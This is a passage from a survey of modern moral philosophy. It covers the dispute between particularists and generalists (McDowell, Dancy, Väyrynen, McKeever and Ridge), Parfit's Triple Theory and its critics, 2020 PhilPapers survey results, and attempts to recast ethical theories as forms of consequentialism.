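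DeGrazia discusses five well-known publications, chosen because he finds them powerful, so "rarely" rests on his experience rather than a count. One of them, the philosopher Tom Regan's case for animal rights, does apply a theory, after arguing for it from judgements about cases. DeGrazia's account also covers people who start from a theory they are sure of, since the theory is then the norm they rely on. This makes the account hard to refute, but it also means that applying a theory is one acceptable way of arguing among several.

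The method depends on how well the judgment about the familiar case carries over to the new one. Thomson's readers may agree about the violinist and still deny that the same consideration counts as much in a pregnancy, because the woman is the fetus's mother or because she knew she might conceive.

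## 1979 to the present: particularists deny that morality rests on principles

DeGrazia and the casuists recommend arguing from one case to another, which seems to assume that what mattered in the familiar case will matter in the same way in the new one. Particularists deny that anything guarantees this. Ross thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more. A particularist thinks that a promise may give a reason to act in one case and none in another. If so, even a theory as loose as Ross's assumes too much regularity.

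### McDowell on what a kind person knows

Philosophers often work out which principles of right conduct are correct and then describe a virtuous person as someone disposed to follow them. In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) reversed this order and started with the virtuous person, as he thought Aristotle had. McDowell does not usually call himself a particularist, but particularists often cite him as an inspiration.

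McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and needs no other reason to act. If they also needed the prospect of a good reputation, we would not call the act kind. But noticing feelings isn't enough. Suppose a teacher has to take a prize back from a pupil who cheated. This will upset the pupil, but the runner-up has a right to the prize, and a teacher who only spared people's feelings would act wrongly. McDowell concluded that nobody can fully have one virtue without being alert to what the others require, and he described virtue as a single ability to recognise what situations demand.

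McDowell found it quite implausible that anyone could write down an adult's moral outlook as a set of rules from which to deduce a verdict once the facts are in. However carefully people drew up their own rules, they would meet cases in which applying them mechanically struck them as wrong, and not because they had changed their minds. He therefore doubted that virtue, if it is a kind of knowledge, is knowledge of such rules.

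Without rules to follow, it is hard to see how anyone's moral judgements could be consistent. McDowell answered with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and he writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing what he did before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with his having understood. We are right to be confident that most people will write 1002, but we can't base that confidence on a mechanism inside them that keeps them to the rule, since our only evidence for the mechanism is the behaviour we have already seen. McDowell thought our confidence rests on people's shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement can depend on it without being irrational.

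McDowell also thought that rules would not make moral learning easier to explain. Children see a few examples of kindness, hear people discuss them, and then recognise kindness in new situations. This is remarkable, but people with a common nature and way of life do pick up similarities in this way. If the children were applying a universal formula, they would have had to guess it from the same few examples, since nobody had ever stated it to them.

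The argument about adding 2 removes one reason to think that there must be a moral formula, but it doesn't show that there is none, since adding 2 does have a formula. McDowell defended the claim that ethics has no formula mostly by appealing to its plausibility to "an unprejudiced eye". A utilitarian, who has a formula, will say that our reaction is mistaken when the formula's verdict strikes us as wrong. McDowell suspected that people who feel that something like utilitarianism must be right want a decision procedure and a kind of reason that anyone could recognise from outside morality. That may explain the theory's appeal, but it doesn't refute the theory. If all rules depend on shared responses, that dependence counts no more against Kant's Categorical Imperative than against a rule of logic.

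McDowell disagreed with Ross about what happens to considerations that do not prevail. He held that when a brave person sees that a situation calls for courage, the situation "silences" the danger. The danger is then no reason at all to run away, rather than a reason that is outweighed. This distinguishes brave people from those who have to overcome a wish to run. The account works less well for the driver who stops for the bleeding stranger, since the driver still owes the friend an apology. But the idea that a consideration can be a reason in one situation and not in another is also the core of the best-known form of particularism.

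### Dancy's holism about reasons

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy (born 1946) first defended particularism in a 1983 paper, "Ethical Particularism and Morally Relevant Properties", and gave his fullest statement of it in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He told Sophie Grace Chappell, the critic of moral theory, that the word "particularism" came from R. M. Hare.

Väyrynen's *Reasons and Moral Principles* (2018) separates three particularist claims: that there are no true moral principles, that there is no good evidence for any, and, the weakest, that morality does not depend on them. The debate has moved towards the weakest claim. Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004) defends a version of it, that people can think and judge morally without a suitable supply of principles. Generalists hold that they cannot. Chappell (2005), reviewing the book, objected that Dancy's claim is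 obviously true if taken literally, just as it is possible to drive from Mexico to Alaska in reverse. She thought the interesting question was whether people can think *well* about morality without principles.

Dancy sets out the main argument in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*. He begins with principles that settle what to do, such as "every act of breaking a promise is wrong". Two such principles can't both be true if they could imply opposite verdicts on the same act. A morality made up of them would therefore have no real conflicts, only mistakes about what the principles are. A theory with one principle, like utilitarianism, avoids the problem, but Dancy rejects it because he thinks more than one kind of feature matters morally.

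That leaves principles like Ross's, which specify what counts for or against an act without settling whether the act is right. Dancy calls the assumption behind them atomism, the view that if a feature is a reason for acting in one case, it must be a reason for acting wherever it occurs. Holism is the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side.

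Dancy begins with examples from outside morality. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know that I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no reason at all to believe that it is red. Similarly, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but when the law interferes in people's private lives, that same fact can be a reason to do it in protest.

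Dancy then asks why moral reasons should work differently. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if those reasons followed a logic of their own. He also gives moral examples. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that is no reason to do it. Someone who has promised not to keep their next three promises doesn't clearly have a reason to break them. Particularists also hold that giving pleasure usually makes an act better, but not when a sadist gets the pleasure from watching his victim.

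### A promise obtained by fraud

Dancy describes how context matters by distinguishing a reason from other facts that affect it. Suppose the driver has agreed to take a friend to a job interview.

- A **reason** counts in favour of an act or against it. Here it is the fact that the driver promised.
- An **enabler** must be present for the reason to count, but doesn't itself favour the act. One enabler is that the lift involves nothing immoral.
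- A **disabler** stops something from being a reason that otherwise would be one.
- An **intensifier** makes a reason stronger. The promise might weigh more if the friend has turned down other lifts because of it. An attenuator makes a reason weaker.

Now suppose the friend invented the interview to get a free ride to the beach. The driver still promised, but the fraud is a disabler, so on Dancy's view the promise is no longer a reason to provide the lift. In the case of the bleeding stranger, the promise remains a reason but something more important outweighs it. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the driver owes afterwards, since a driver who discovers the lie and goes home owes the friend no apology.

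An atomist can say that the fraudulent promise still counts a little but that other considerations outweigh it. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau and Hooker have both made this reply to examples like Dancy's. As Väyrynen points out, examples alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides describe them differently. In the fraud case, though, the atomist's description seems strained, since it implies that the liar has at least a weak claim to the lift.

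A better atomist reply is that Dancy has named only part of the reason. The complete reason is that the driver made an *informed and uncoerced* promise to do something *permissible*. When the friend lies, that reason is absent, so no reason has changed its force. Hooker and the philosopher Joseph Raz have defended this view. Dancy answers that the added conditions play a different role from the promise, since nobody drives a friend to an interview *because* the friend didn't lie. He says the long description guarantees that it contains a reason, but is not itself a reason. Another worry is that complete reasons would contain so many facts that the same reason would hardly ever occur twice.

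Dancy seems right that "I promised" and "you didn't trick me" play different roles when people explain themselves, but the difference may reflect only how we talk. *Particularism and Supervenience*, by Caj Strandberg, gives a pragmatic account of the distinction, on which people mention whatever is worth mentioning and usually take the absence of fraud for granted. If that is all there is to the distinction, holism loses its main support.

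Other critics accept that many reasons vary but look for deeper reasons that do not. Lying may not always count against an act, as McNaughton's card game suggests, but dishonesty may. Roger Crisp, who has defended a view like this, argues in *Ethics without reasons?* that Dancy's examples involve only reasons that depend on deeper ones. He adds that it is hard to see how causing suffering to an animal could fail to count against an act. Dancy can allow a few constant reasons, provided they are constant because of what they are about and not because reasons have to be. But he thinks even cruelty may sometimes be called for. Rebecca Stangl has proposed a middle position, in which virtues do not always count in an act's favor but vices always count against it. Mercy can make a judge's decision worse, for instance, if it makes the sentence unjust.

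### Does particularism follow from holism?

The argument from holism to particularism is short. A moral principle assigns a fixed role to some feature, such as being a promise. If holism is true, features do not have fixed roles, so principles can't describe how moral reasons work, and moral thought can't depend on them.

The strongest generalist reply is that the particularist conclusion doesn't follow from holism, because a principle can include its own exceptions. An example is "the fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless you promised because of fraud or force". This principle applies to everyone, and it is consistent with holism because it makes a promise a reason in some contexts and not in others. Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge developed this reply in the early 2000s. McKeever and Ridge also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral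 Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

McKeever and Ridge read Kant, one of the most famous generalists, as holding that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the Categorical Imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Happiness then behaves as holists say reasons do, yet a single principle determines when it counts. The same is true of pleasure for a utilitarian who gives no weight to sadistic pleasures. Hooker thinks Dancy's distinctions between reasons, enablers and disablers are unnecessary, and argues in a later paper on particularism that they would not establish particularism even if they were sound.

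Dancy replies that holism and principles may be logically compatible, but that if holism is true, it would be a "cosmic accident" if moral reasons fitted a set of principles. This weakens his argument from a proof to a claim about what best explains how reasons vary between cases. He also assumes that this variation has no common source. If goodness *is* pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures never count.

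Chappell turns the charge against the particularists. Most people believe that there is always something seriously wrong with killing an innocent person, and that no circumstance cancels it. If they are right, a particularist has to treat this as an enormous coincidence or admit that it happens for a reason, which someone could state as a rule about killing the innocent.

So the argument from holism fails as a deduction, and as an argument to the best explanation it seems to favor particularism no more than generalism. Particularists can still fairly ask generalists whether anybody can produce the principles.

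### Listed exceptions, hedges and defaults

Dancy doubts that the list of exceptions ever ends. The rule about keeping promises needs exceptions for promises obtained by fraud or force, promises to do something immoral, promises from which the other person has released us, and perhaps many more. Someone may eventually run out of counterexamples, but perhaps only because they failed to imagine more.

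McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of disablers must be finite because people sometimes know what is right. To know that a promise counts in a particular case, I have to be sensitive to whether anything disables it. If there were endlessly many possible disablers with no pattern to them, no human could reliably tell whether one was present. Critics reply that we can know something without ruling out everything that could make us wrong. I can know that the milk is fresh, for example, without a theory of all the ways milk goes off. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, also thinks generalists need to say more about why human limits should restrict how complicated moral facts can be.

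Väyrynen proposes that a principle may be hedged, meaning that it allows for exceptions without listing them. Such a principle can be trivial. "Breaking promises is wrong, other things being equal" explains nothing if it means only that breaking promises is wrong except when it isn't. Väyrynen gives the hedge content by asking why a feature, such as breaking a promise, matters morally.

Inequality may be bad because it is unfair, or because it fails to benefit everybody. Such a reason would explain why inequality is bad when it is, and also why it sometimes isn't. For example, if a person has less through their own free choice, the inequality isn't unfair. Nobody has to list the exceptions in advance, since anyone who understands the reason behind the principle that inequality is bad can recognise a new one.

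The driver's promise can be treated the same way. Perhaps promises matter because people need to be able to give one another assurances freely and rely on them. If a friend lies to get the promise, the driver has not given it freely and with an understanding of what it involved. A promise made at gunpoint is not freely given either. This account explains more than a list of exceptions does, because it shows what the exceptions have in common. A particularist can still ask whether the account has exceptions of its own, and Väyrynen admits that what counts as an explanation in ethics remains disputed.

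McKeever and Ridge also give a role to "default principles", which state that a feature provides a reason as long as nothing interferes. They think even someone who knows only that a particular promise provides a reason relies on such a principle. They also think a person of complete practical wisdom, who judges reliably in all sorts of new situations, would at least implicitly grasp principles without exceptions. Critics doubt that anyone is so wise. Uri Leibowitz, for example, treats moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly new circumstances.

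Hedged and default principles answer a narrower question than the one Ross asked. They may show that promises, pain and inequality matter in regular ways, but they don't provide a way to reach a verdict when the driver's promise conflicts with a stranger's need.

### How could anyone learn moral words?

In 2000 Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used the way people learn language to argue against particularism. Children learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new acts, and other speakers understand them. If right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe without moral words, children would have no pattern to learn and could only guess whether the word applied to a new act. They concluded that if people understand "right", there must be a pattern, and a principle would state it.

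Dancy replies with an analogy to the word "and". Its uses go beyond joining two things together, which is what most people would say it does. They include "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher", and a parent's question to a child found downstairs at midnight, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand all of these without deriving them from a core meaning. They know a range of things that "and" can do, and this lets them understand new uses. Dancy thinks that a person of moral experience similarly knows the range of differences that cruelty or a promise can make.

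The learning argument probably shows that moral words follow *some* pattern, since otherwise nobody could use them. But people can follow a pattern they can't state, as Rawls pointed out about grammar. That supports McDowell more than the generalists, although a generalist can reply that a pattern nobody has yet stated may still be possible to state.

Particularists have more difficulty explaining moral knowledge. Dancy says that we learn from experience what to look out for. Someone who learns that tact mattered at one funeral knows that it might matter at the next. Väyrynen worries that this is too weak to explain how people reliably get new cases right, because such reminders leave open how the new case will turn out. In practice we approach a case of pain or lying with some expectation of how it will matter.

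### Flattening, and the retreat to default reasons

A related objection is that particularism puts all features on the same moral footing. If any feature can be a reason in the right context, then killing someone and wearing red shoelaces seem alike, since each matters in some circumstances and not in others. Wearing red shoelaces is wrong, for instance, when they signal to an accomplice that the guard has left. Yet people think killing matters in some deeper way, and a moral view that can't explain why leaves out something important.

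Dancy's answer is that some features are *default* reasons. Pain counts against an act unless something prevents it from counting, so we need an explanation only when it doesn't count. Shoelaces matter only if something makes them matter. The moral relevance of both killing and shoelaces therefore depends on context, but only killing is relevant by default. Margaret Little and Mark Lance, who are sympathetic to particularism, go further. They treat "lying is wrong" as true in privileged conditions, from which other situations depart. For example, when friends play a game that involves deceiving one another, the rule against lying loses its usual point.

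Default reasons answer the flattening objection and help explain moral knowledge, since a person who knows that pain is normally bad has a starting point for judging particular cases. Critics object that particularists who accept default reasons give up their case against principles, because "pain counts against an act unless something prevents it" looks very much like a moral principle.

Chappell presses this point with an example from medicine. We would accept a doctor's explanation that a man lost consciousness because he breathed in chloroform, which reached his brain through his blood. If the doctor said instead that the man had breathed in the vapour from some honey, we would want to know more. The chloroform explanation satisfies us only because we assume that chloroform normally works like that. Dancy insists that moral explanations work like other explanations, so Chappell concludes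 that they too must depend on assumptions about how things normally go.

Dancy replies that such assumptions aren't principles. He thinks a principle has to determine and explain the moral status of every act it applies to, and to guide people in new cases. Statements about what normally matters give no guidance in exceptional cases. Chappell answers that this definition makes particularism too easy to accept. Even Anscombe, who defended absolute prohibitions, did not think that principles settle every moral question, so by Dancy's definition she would be a particularist.

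Chappell seems right that the dispute is now one of degree. Dancy himself wrote that the truth may lie between the two positions. Default reasons bring his view closer to Ross's, but the two still differ. Someone who believes in default reasons can say that a fraudulent promise counts for nothing without believing that anyone could list all the other ways a promise might fail to count.

### Can we trust a particularist?

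Hooker's best-known objection is practical. People gain enormously from cooperating, but they can cooperate only if they can predict what others will do. If I lend money to someone who accepts the principle that people should repay their debts, I know what to expect. A borrower who decides each case on its merits might sincerely conclude that this debt gives no reason to pay.

Dancy answers that we can generally rely on people to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without knowing any principles of good sense. A particularist who judges well will repay borrowed money because the debt is a good reason to repay it. Chappell accepts that both particularists and people who follow principles can be predictable, but thinks it is easier to work out what follows from someone's principles than how a particularist will weigh every feature of a case.

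The comparison depends on what kind of generalist we have in mind. Someone who always repays debts is easier to predict than someone who follows a hedged principle and uses judgement to decide when the hedge applies. Most generalists now recommend something like the second approach. As principles become better accounts of morality, they may help less with trust. Research in other fields often finds that simple rules do better than expert judgement, and this may be relevant. But in medicine, for example, we can check later whether a prediction was correct, and we have no similar check for moral verdicts.

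Principles may also keep people from making excuses for themselves. Anyone who wants to break a promise can find some difference between this promise and the ones that other people ought to keep. Dancy's remedy is to look again as hard as one can and ask whether one's own case is really so different. Generalists consider this unrealistic, because the person looking again still has the same motive for getting it wrong. Someone who has publicly adopted a principle beforehand will find excuses harder to make. Chappell thinks part of the point of ethics is to let us say "that would be murder" and stop deliberating.

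Particularists think that principles distort judgement. McNaughton, who defended particularism before his work on Ross, called them "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". People who rely on principles may notice only the features their principles mention. They may also refuse to make an obviously correct decision because they can't square it with an earlier one. Väyrynen replies that a rule can be a valuable guide precisely because it is too simple, an idea also found in recent accounts that treat moral theories as models.

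Hooker's objection about trust does not show that particularism is false, as Chappell in effect recognises in a review. A particularist could say that there are no exceptionless principles about promises but that societies do better when most people behave as if there were, much as some utilitarians recommend common-sense morality as a decision procedure. The objection is stronger against Dancy than against particularism itself, because he also recommends that people do without principles.

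### One truth in each case, and no theory

If the particularists are right, ethics is not utilitarianism, because no general claim about well-being explains why every right act is right. It is also not Kantian ethics, contractualism or Ross's pluralism, which all rely on principles that apply across cases. Particularism is therefore a broader objection to identifying ethics with a theory than Williams's criticisms, which count mainly against theories that reduce many ethical ideas to a few.

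In its weakest form, particularism holds only that morality doesn't depend on principles, which still allows some principles to be true. A utilitarian principle might even happen to match every correct moral verdict. But it wouldn't explain why those verdicts were correct, and few utilitarians would be content with that.

Particularists can accept that there are moral truths and that these do not vary with opinion. Väyrynen points out that both sides agree that some moral claims are correct and that people can know them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists hold that the relevant features of an act in its context determine its moral status. On that view, it can be true that the driver should take the stranger to hospital, and anyone who disagrees has overlooked or misjudged something. McDowell did not think there is always one right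 answer, but he held that where there is one, a virtuous person can tell what it is. He thought this should make people humble, because selfish fantasies distort what we see.

A particularist can therefore say that each case has its own moral truth and that no theory contains them all. Even if the generalists are right, it doesn't follow that ethics is any one theory. Bentham, Kant and Ross were all generalists, but they disagreed about which principles are true.

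## 1993 to the present: whether the main theories really disagree

Utilitarians, Kantians, contractualists and followers of Ross all believe in moral principles, and they have spent much of the past century trying to refute one another. PhilPapers describes it as a natural step for philosophers who have constructed theories to debate which one gives the best account of morality. Some philosophers now doubt that the theories are rivals. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) argued that the best versions of three of these theories forbid the same acts. Others argue that consequentialism is flexible enough to fit almost any set of moral verdicts, so that no verdict counts against it. If either argument succeeds, it matters much less which theory people identify with ethics.

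### Parfit's route from Kant to rule consequentialism

Parfit thought disagreement was one of the strongest reasons to doubt that there are moral truths. Like Sidgwick, he held that when opponents have no reason to trust their own judgement over the other side's, they should all have doubts. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to show that three groups of opponents agree more than they realise. The core of the argument comes from lectures he gave in 2002, according to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

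Parfit started from Kant's formula of universal law, which forbids acting on a maxim, or personal policy, that one could not will as a universal law. Many Kantians had regretfully concluded that nobody could make the formula work. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Parfit (2017) describes two changes that he thought would save it.

The first change is to stop judging acts by the agent's policy. An egoist whose policy is to do whatever is best for himself may keep his promises to protect his reputation, and may rescue a drowning child in hope of a reward. The policy is bad, but these acts aren't wrong.

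The other change is to ask what everyone could rationally will, rather than what the agent could. Suppose a man can save his own life only by murdering someone. He might rationally will that everyone believe such murders permissible, since even if that belief later led someone to murder him, he would otherwise already be dead, but his victim could not rationally will it. With both changes made, Parfit argued as follows.

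1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose acceptance by everyone is something that each person could rationally will.
2. Everyone could rationally will the acceptance of the principles that would make things go best. Parfit called these principles "optimific".
3. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will.
4. So everyone ought to follow the optimific principles.

Parfit's conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism. Suppose a lifeboat can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers both. One woman is on the nearer rock, and five people are on the other. Parfit held that people often have sufficient reason to choose either what is best for themselves or what is best impartially, so neither choice is irrational. The woman could therefore rationally will the principle of saving the most people, even though she would drown. The five could not rationally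 will a principle of going to the nearest rock, because it is worse both for them and impartially. Saving the most people is the only one of the two principles that all six could rationally will, and it also has the better results.

The argument is less secure if the person on the nearer rock is somebody's daughter, because her father may have no sufficient reason to will a principle that leaves her to drown. Parfit answered that a universal principle applies at all times, so this one would save a vast number of other lives, which could outweigh any reasonable concern for one's own family. But then whether the father could rationally will the principle depends on how many people will live after him, which seems odd.

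Parfit next argued that nobody could reasonably reject the optimific principles, because somebody would have a stronger objection to any alternative. To argue this he had to change Scanlon's contractualism too, because Scanlon doesn't let people add their complaints together. Parfit imagined doctors who could give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand others five more years each. He thought the thousand could reasonably object to a principle that favours the one person, because together they would lose 5,000 years.

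Parfit also wanted people to be able to object to a principle because it would make things go worse, even if it made nobody worse off. An energy policy might greatly lower the quality of life in later centuries, but it would also change who met whom and which children they had. The people alive then would owe their existence to the policy, so none of them could complain that it had harmed them. Parfit quotes Scanlon's contrary view that "impersonal values are not themselves grounds for reasonable rejection".

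Parfit called the result the Triple Theory. It holds that an act is wrong just when it breaches a principle that would make things go best, that no one could reasonably reject, and that is the only principle everyone could rationally will. He said that Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists were "climbing the same mountain on different sides", and *On What Matters* was originally to be called *Climbing the Mountain*, according to McNaughton and Rawling in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*. The London Review of Books' review of *On What Matters* recalls a precedent, R. M. Hare's claim that whatever is systematic in Kant turns out to be utilitarian.

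Parfit's convergence includes rule consequentialists but not act utilitarians. In Ross's example of the 1,001 units, the best rules about promises and the Triple Theory would presumably both require keeping the promise, while act utilitarianism still requires breaking it. So the convergence does not settle the dispute between Ross and the utilitarians of his day, and it leaves out the theory that people have most often wanted to identify with ethics. Parfit did not regard act consequentialism as indefensible. In a third volume, published in 2017, he tried to narrow the gap, partly by treating impartial reasons to do the most good as an external rival to morality, like egoism.

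### The objections of Wolf, Wood and Scanlon

*On What Matters* includes four commentaries, by Susan Wolf, Barbara Herman, Allen Wood and Scanlon, according to The New York Review of Books. Wolf thought it was a mistake to try to merge the theories. In her view, each contains an important insight about how to live and treats different features of life as important, so revising one to agree with the others is likely to remove what made it valuable.

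Her main example was autonomy. In his version of Kant, Parfit asks what people *could* rationally consent to, whereas respect for autonomy often forbids treating people in ways they do not *actually* consent to. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion could rationally consent to it, since it would save her life, but she doesn't. Parfit replied that he had never denied the importance of actual consent, and that everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without it.

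This gives the verdict Wolf wants in the Witness's case. But a rule consequentialist has to add that patients have this right because things go best when doctors recognise it. A Kantian would say that it is her body and her life, and would not expect the right to disappear if statistics showed that recognising it no longer had the best results.

Wood objected to Parfit's method of testing principles on trolley problems. He thought it leads philosophers to assume that value belongs chiefly to states of affairs, such as how many people survive, and to leave out the rights and entitlements that people have in real situations. Parfit answered that most philosophers who use such cases, including Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, do so to argue against consequentialism. He is right about their conclusions, but when a case specifies little except who will die, readers don't have much else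 to consider.

Parfit also pointed out that his critics disagreed with each other, since Wolf wanted him to rely more on particular cases and Wood wanted him to rely more on general principles. Parfit thought moral philosophers needed both.

Scanlon called his commentary "How I Am Not a Kantian". A distinction from his 1982 paper shows where Parfit's argument is weakest. Scanlon noted that an unusually self-sacrificing person might accept a principle that imposes severe hardship on her, though neither accepting nor refusing it would be unreasonable. He therefore asked which principles people could reasonably reject, rather than which they could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of the key differences between Scanlon and Rawls, who looked for principles that everyone would agree to.

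The woman on the rock may be able to will the principle that leaves her to drown, but it doesn't follow that she has no reasonable objection to it. Parfit also needs to claim that the five have a stronger objection to the alternative. Since each of the five stands to lose the same thing she does, their objection is clearly stronger only if they may add their objections together. Allowing them to do so is one of the changes Parfit made to Scanlon's theory.

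Otsuka (2009), in *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, objects to a different step in Parfit's argument. Suppose someone can save a stranger's life only by destroying another person's leg. Many people think this would be wrong. Parfit did not let them appeal to that belief when choosing principles, because the choice is supposed to determine what is wrong. He thought their other reasons would favour saving the life. Otsuka argues instead that people could have decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit such harm. Their sense that it is wrong may be what makes them notice those reasons.

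Another difficulty is that Parfit defined the "best" outcome as the one everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view. If everyone has strong impartial reason to want nobody harmed as a means, then the "best" outcome is one in which nobody is, whatever else is at stake. Parfit's rule consequentialism would then be consequentialist mostly in name, because it would forbid just what its traditional opponents forbid.

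Parfit was more cautious about the Triple Theory than the image of the mountain suggests. He wrote in 2017 that he had given strong reasons to accept the theory but had not claimed that we ought to accept it. He added that people could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with their intuitions.

### What philosophers accept

Philosophers show little sign of converging on one theory. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. One question, which 1,741 of them answered, asked whether they accepted or leaned towards deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics, and they could choose more than one. Deontological theories, including Kant's and Ross's, hold that an act can be wrong even though it would do the most good.

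| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

No theory has a majority. About 15% of respondents endorsed a combination of answers, and another 18% or so gave some other reply, including 31 who wrote in pluralism and 23 who wrote in particularism. Philosophers who had also answered in 2009 had moved slightly towards virtue ethics and away from consequentialism, by about four percentage points each, relative to the other options.

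Of the 984 respondents to another question, 54.6% accepted or leaned towards moral generalism and 33.7% towards particularism. Counting only those who chose a single answer, the figures are 53.0% and 32.0%. So about a third of respondents doubt that morality rests on the kind of principles Parfit was trying to reconcile.

Parfit argued that the best versions of the theories agree, not that their supporters do, so the survey can't refute him. A respondent who chose two theories may believe that they converge, that each covers part of morality, or that both have some merit. Contractualism was not an option, and rule consequentialism was not listed separately. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, and it covers people who publish mainly in English. Even so, the results make it hard to say that the profession identifies ethics with any one theory.

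The same philosophers agreed rather more about cases. In the runaway trolley case, 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not. In the footbridge case, 56% would not push the man and 22% would. This resembles what Toulmin saw on the commission, whose members agreed about what to do before they agreed about why, although a fifth to a quarter of the philosophers gave neither answer in each case.

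### Ann, Ben and the consequentialisers

Parfit revised three theories until they agreed. Another group of philosophers argues that consequentialism can yield almost any verdict on its own. The American philosopher James Dreier set out the main ideas in a 1993 paper, "Structures of Normative Theories", and defended them in a 2011 paper. Douglas Portmore surveyed the project, by then known as consequentialising, in 2009. It aims to show that every plausible ethical view has an extensionally equivalent consequentialist version, meaning one that gives the same verdict in every possible case.

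This depends on a broad definition of consequentialism. Suikkanen, in *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics* (2021), gives one with three parts:

- in any situation, an agent has a set of options, only one of which the agent can take;
- we can rank the options by how good their consequences are;
- which options are right and wrong depends only on that ranking.

Classical utilitarians rank options by total happiness and count only the top one as right. Other consequentialists can change how options are ranked or which ones count as right.

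The easiest change is to count the act itself as part of its outcome. In Ross's example, a consequentialist can say that breaking a promise is bad in itself, equivalent to a loss of 50 units. Breaking the promise then produces 1,001 − 50 = 951 units, and keeping it produces 1,000, so the consequentialist agrees with Ross that the promise should be kept.

Counting broken promises as bad isn't enough by itself to match the view that promises bind. Suppose a woman could stop two strangers from breaking equally important promises by breaking one of her own. If every broken promise makes the outcome 50 units worse, she should break hers, since one broken promise is better than two. Most people who think promises bind would say she should keep her promise.

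Killing raises the same problem. Suppose Ben is about to kill five people, and Ann can prevent this only by killing an innocent bystander. Many people believe it would be wrong for her to do so. A consequentialist who simply treats each killing as very bad will disagree, because five killings are worse than one. Dreier and others therefore let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing.

| Point of view | Better outcome | Worse outcome | What Ann ought to do |
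|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ann kills one person | Ben kills five people | Kill the bystander |
| Ann's | Ben kills five people | Ann kills one person | Refuse |

The outcome in which Ann kills is worse relative to her because she is the killer. She can still agree that, from a neutral point of view, it would be better if only one person died. If she also believes that she may not kill one person today to stop herself from killing five tomorrow, the ranking of outcomes has to depend on the time as well as the person.

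Critics doubt that "worse relative to Ann" means anything, since it is supposed to mean neither that an outcome is simply worse nor that it is worse *for* Ann, in the sense that she suffers from it. Mark Schroeder pressed this objection in 2007, and Suikkanen replied. Perhaps the clearest reading is that the ranking shows what Ann should prefer. That makes sense, but it gives up something that attracted people to consequentialism, the idea in Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence that everyone should aim at the same good, seen from the point of view of the universe. If the ranking changes from person to person, Ann and a bystander who could push her aside may have opposite aims without either having made a mistake.

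### Doing less than the best, and having no right option

Most people also believe that they may sometimes do less than the best. They think a nurse may visit her sister on her day off, for example, even if she could do more good at a shelter. Consequentialists can accommodate this by changing the rule for what is permissible instead of the ranking. A "satisficing" rule permits any option that is good enough, either because its value is above some threshold or because it is reasonably close to the best. Suppose volunteering at the shelter is worth 100 units, visiting the sister 90 and spending the day tormenting the neighbour's dog −20. A rule that permits anything within 15 units of the best permits the first two but not the third.

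The satisficing rule is too permissive in other cases. Suppose a mine has flooded and an engineer can press a button that saves 100 miners or, with equal effort, one that saves only 95 of them. The rule permits saving 95, though nothing seems to excuse that choice. Portmore has proposed ranking options in two ways, one of which gives extra weight to the agent's own interests, and permitting any option that no other option beats on both rankings. The nurse may visit her sister, because the shelter beats the visit on only one ranking, but the engineer must save all 100 miners, because that beats saving 95 on both. A theory like this could also let George the chemist turn down the weapons job, as Scheffler wanted his hybrid theory to do.

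Some people believe in moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. A consequentialist can hold that the deaths of the two children are incomparable, meaning that neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good. If an act is permissible only when its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, then nothing Sophie can do is permissible. The rule still allows a choice between equally good options, such as two identical tins of soup. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, counts at least five ways to get such results.

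Campbell Brown argued in "Consequentialize This" (2011) that there are limits to recasting moral theories as forms of consequentialism. If every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, calling a theory consequentialist would tell us nothing about it. Brown broke the idea of maximising the good into three conditions. A consequentialist theory has to give everyone the same aims and always leave the agent at least one permissible option. Its verdicts in different choices also have to fit together as if they came from one ranking, a condition Brown called dominance. Each condition rules out some moral theories.

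Ann's ranking breaks Brown's condition about shared aims, and the treatment of Sophie's case breaks the one about permissible options. Here Brown and Suikkanen disagree mainly about how to define "consequentialism", and Suikkanen acknowledges that his definition is a stipulation.

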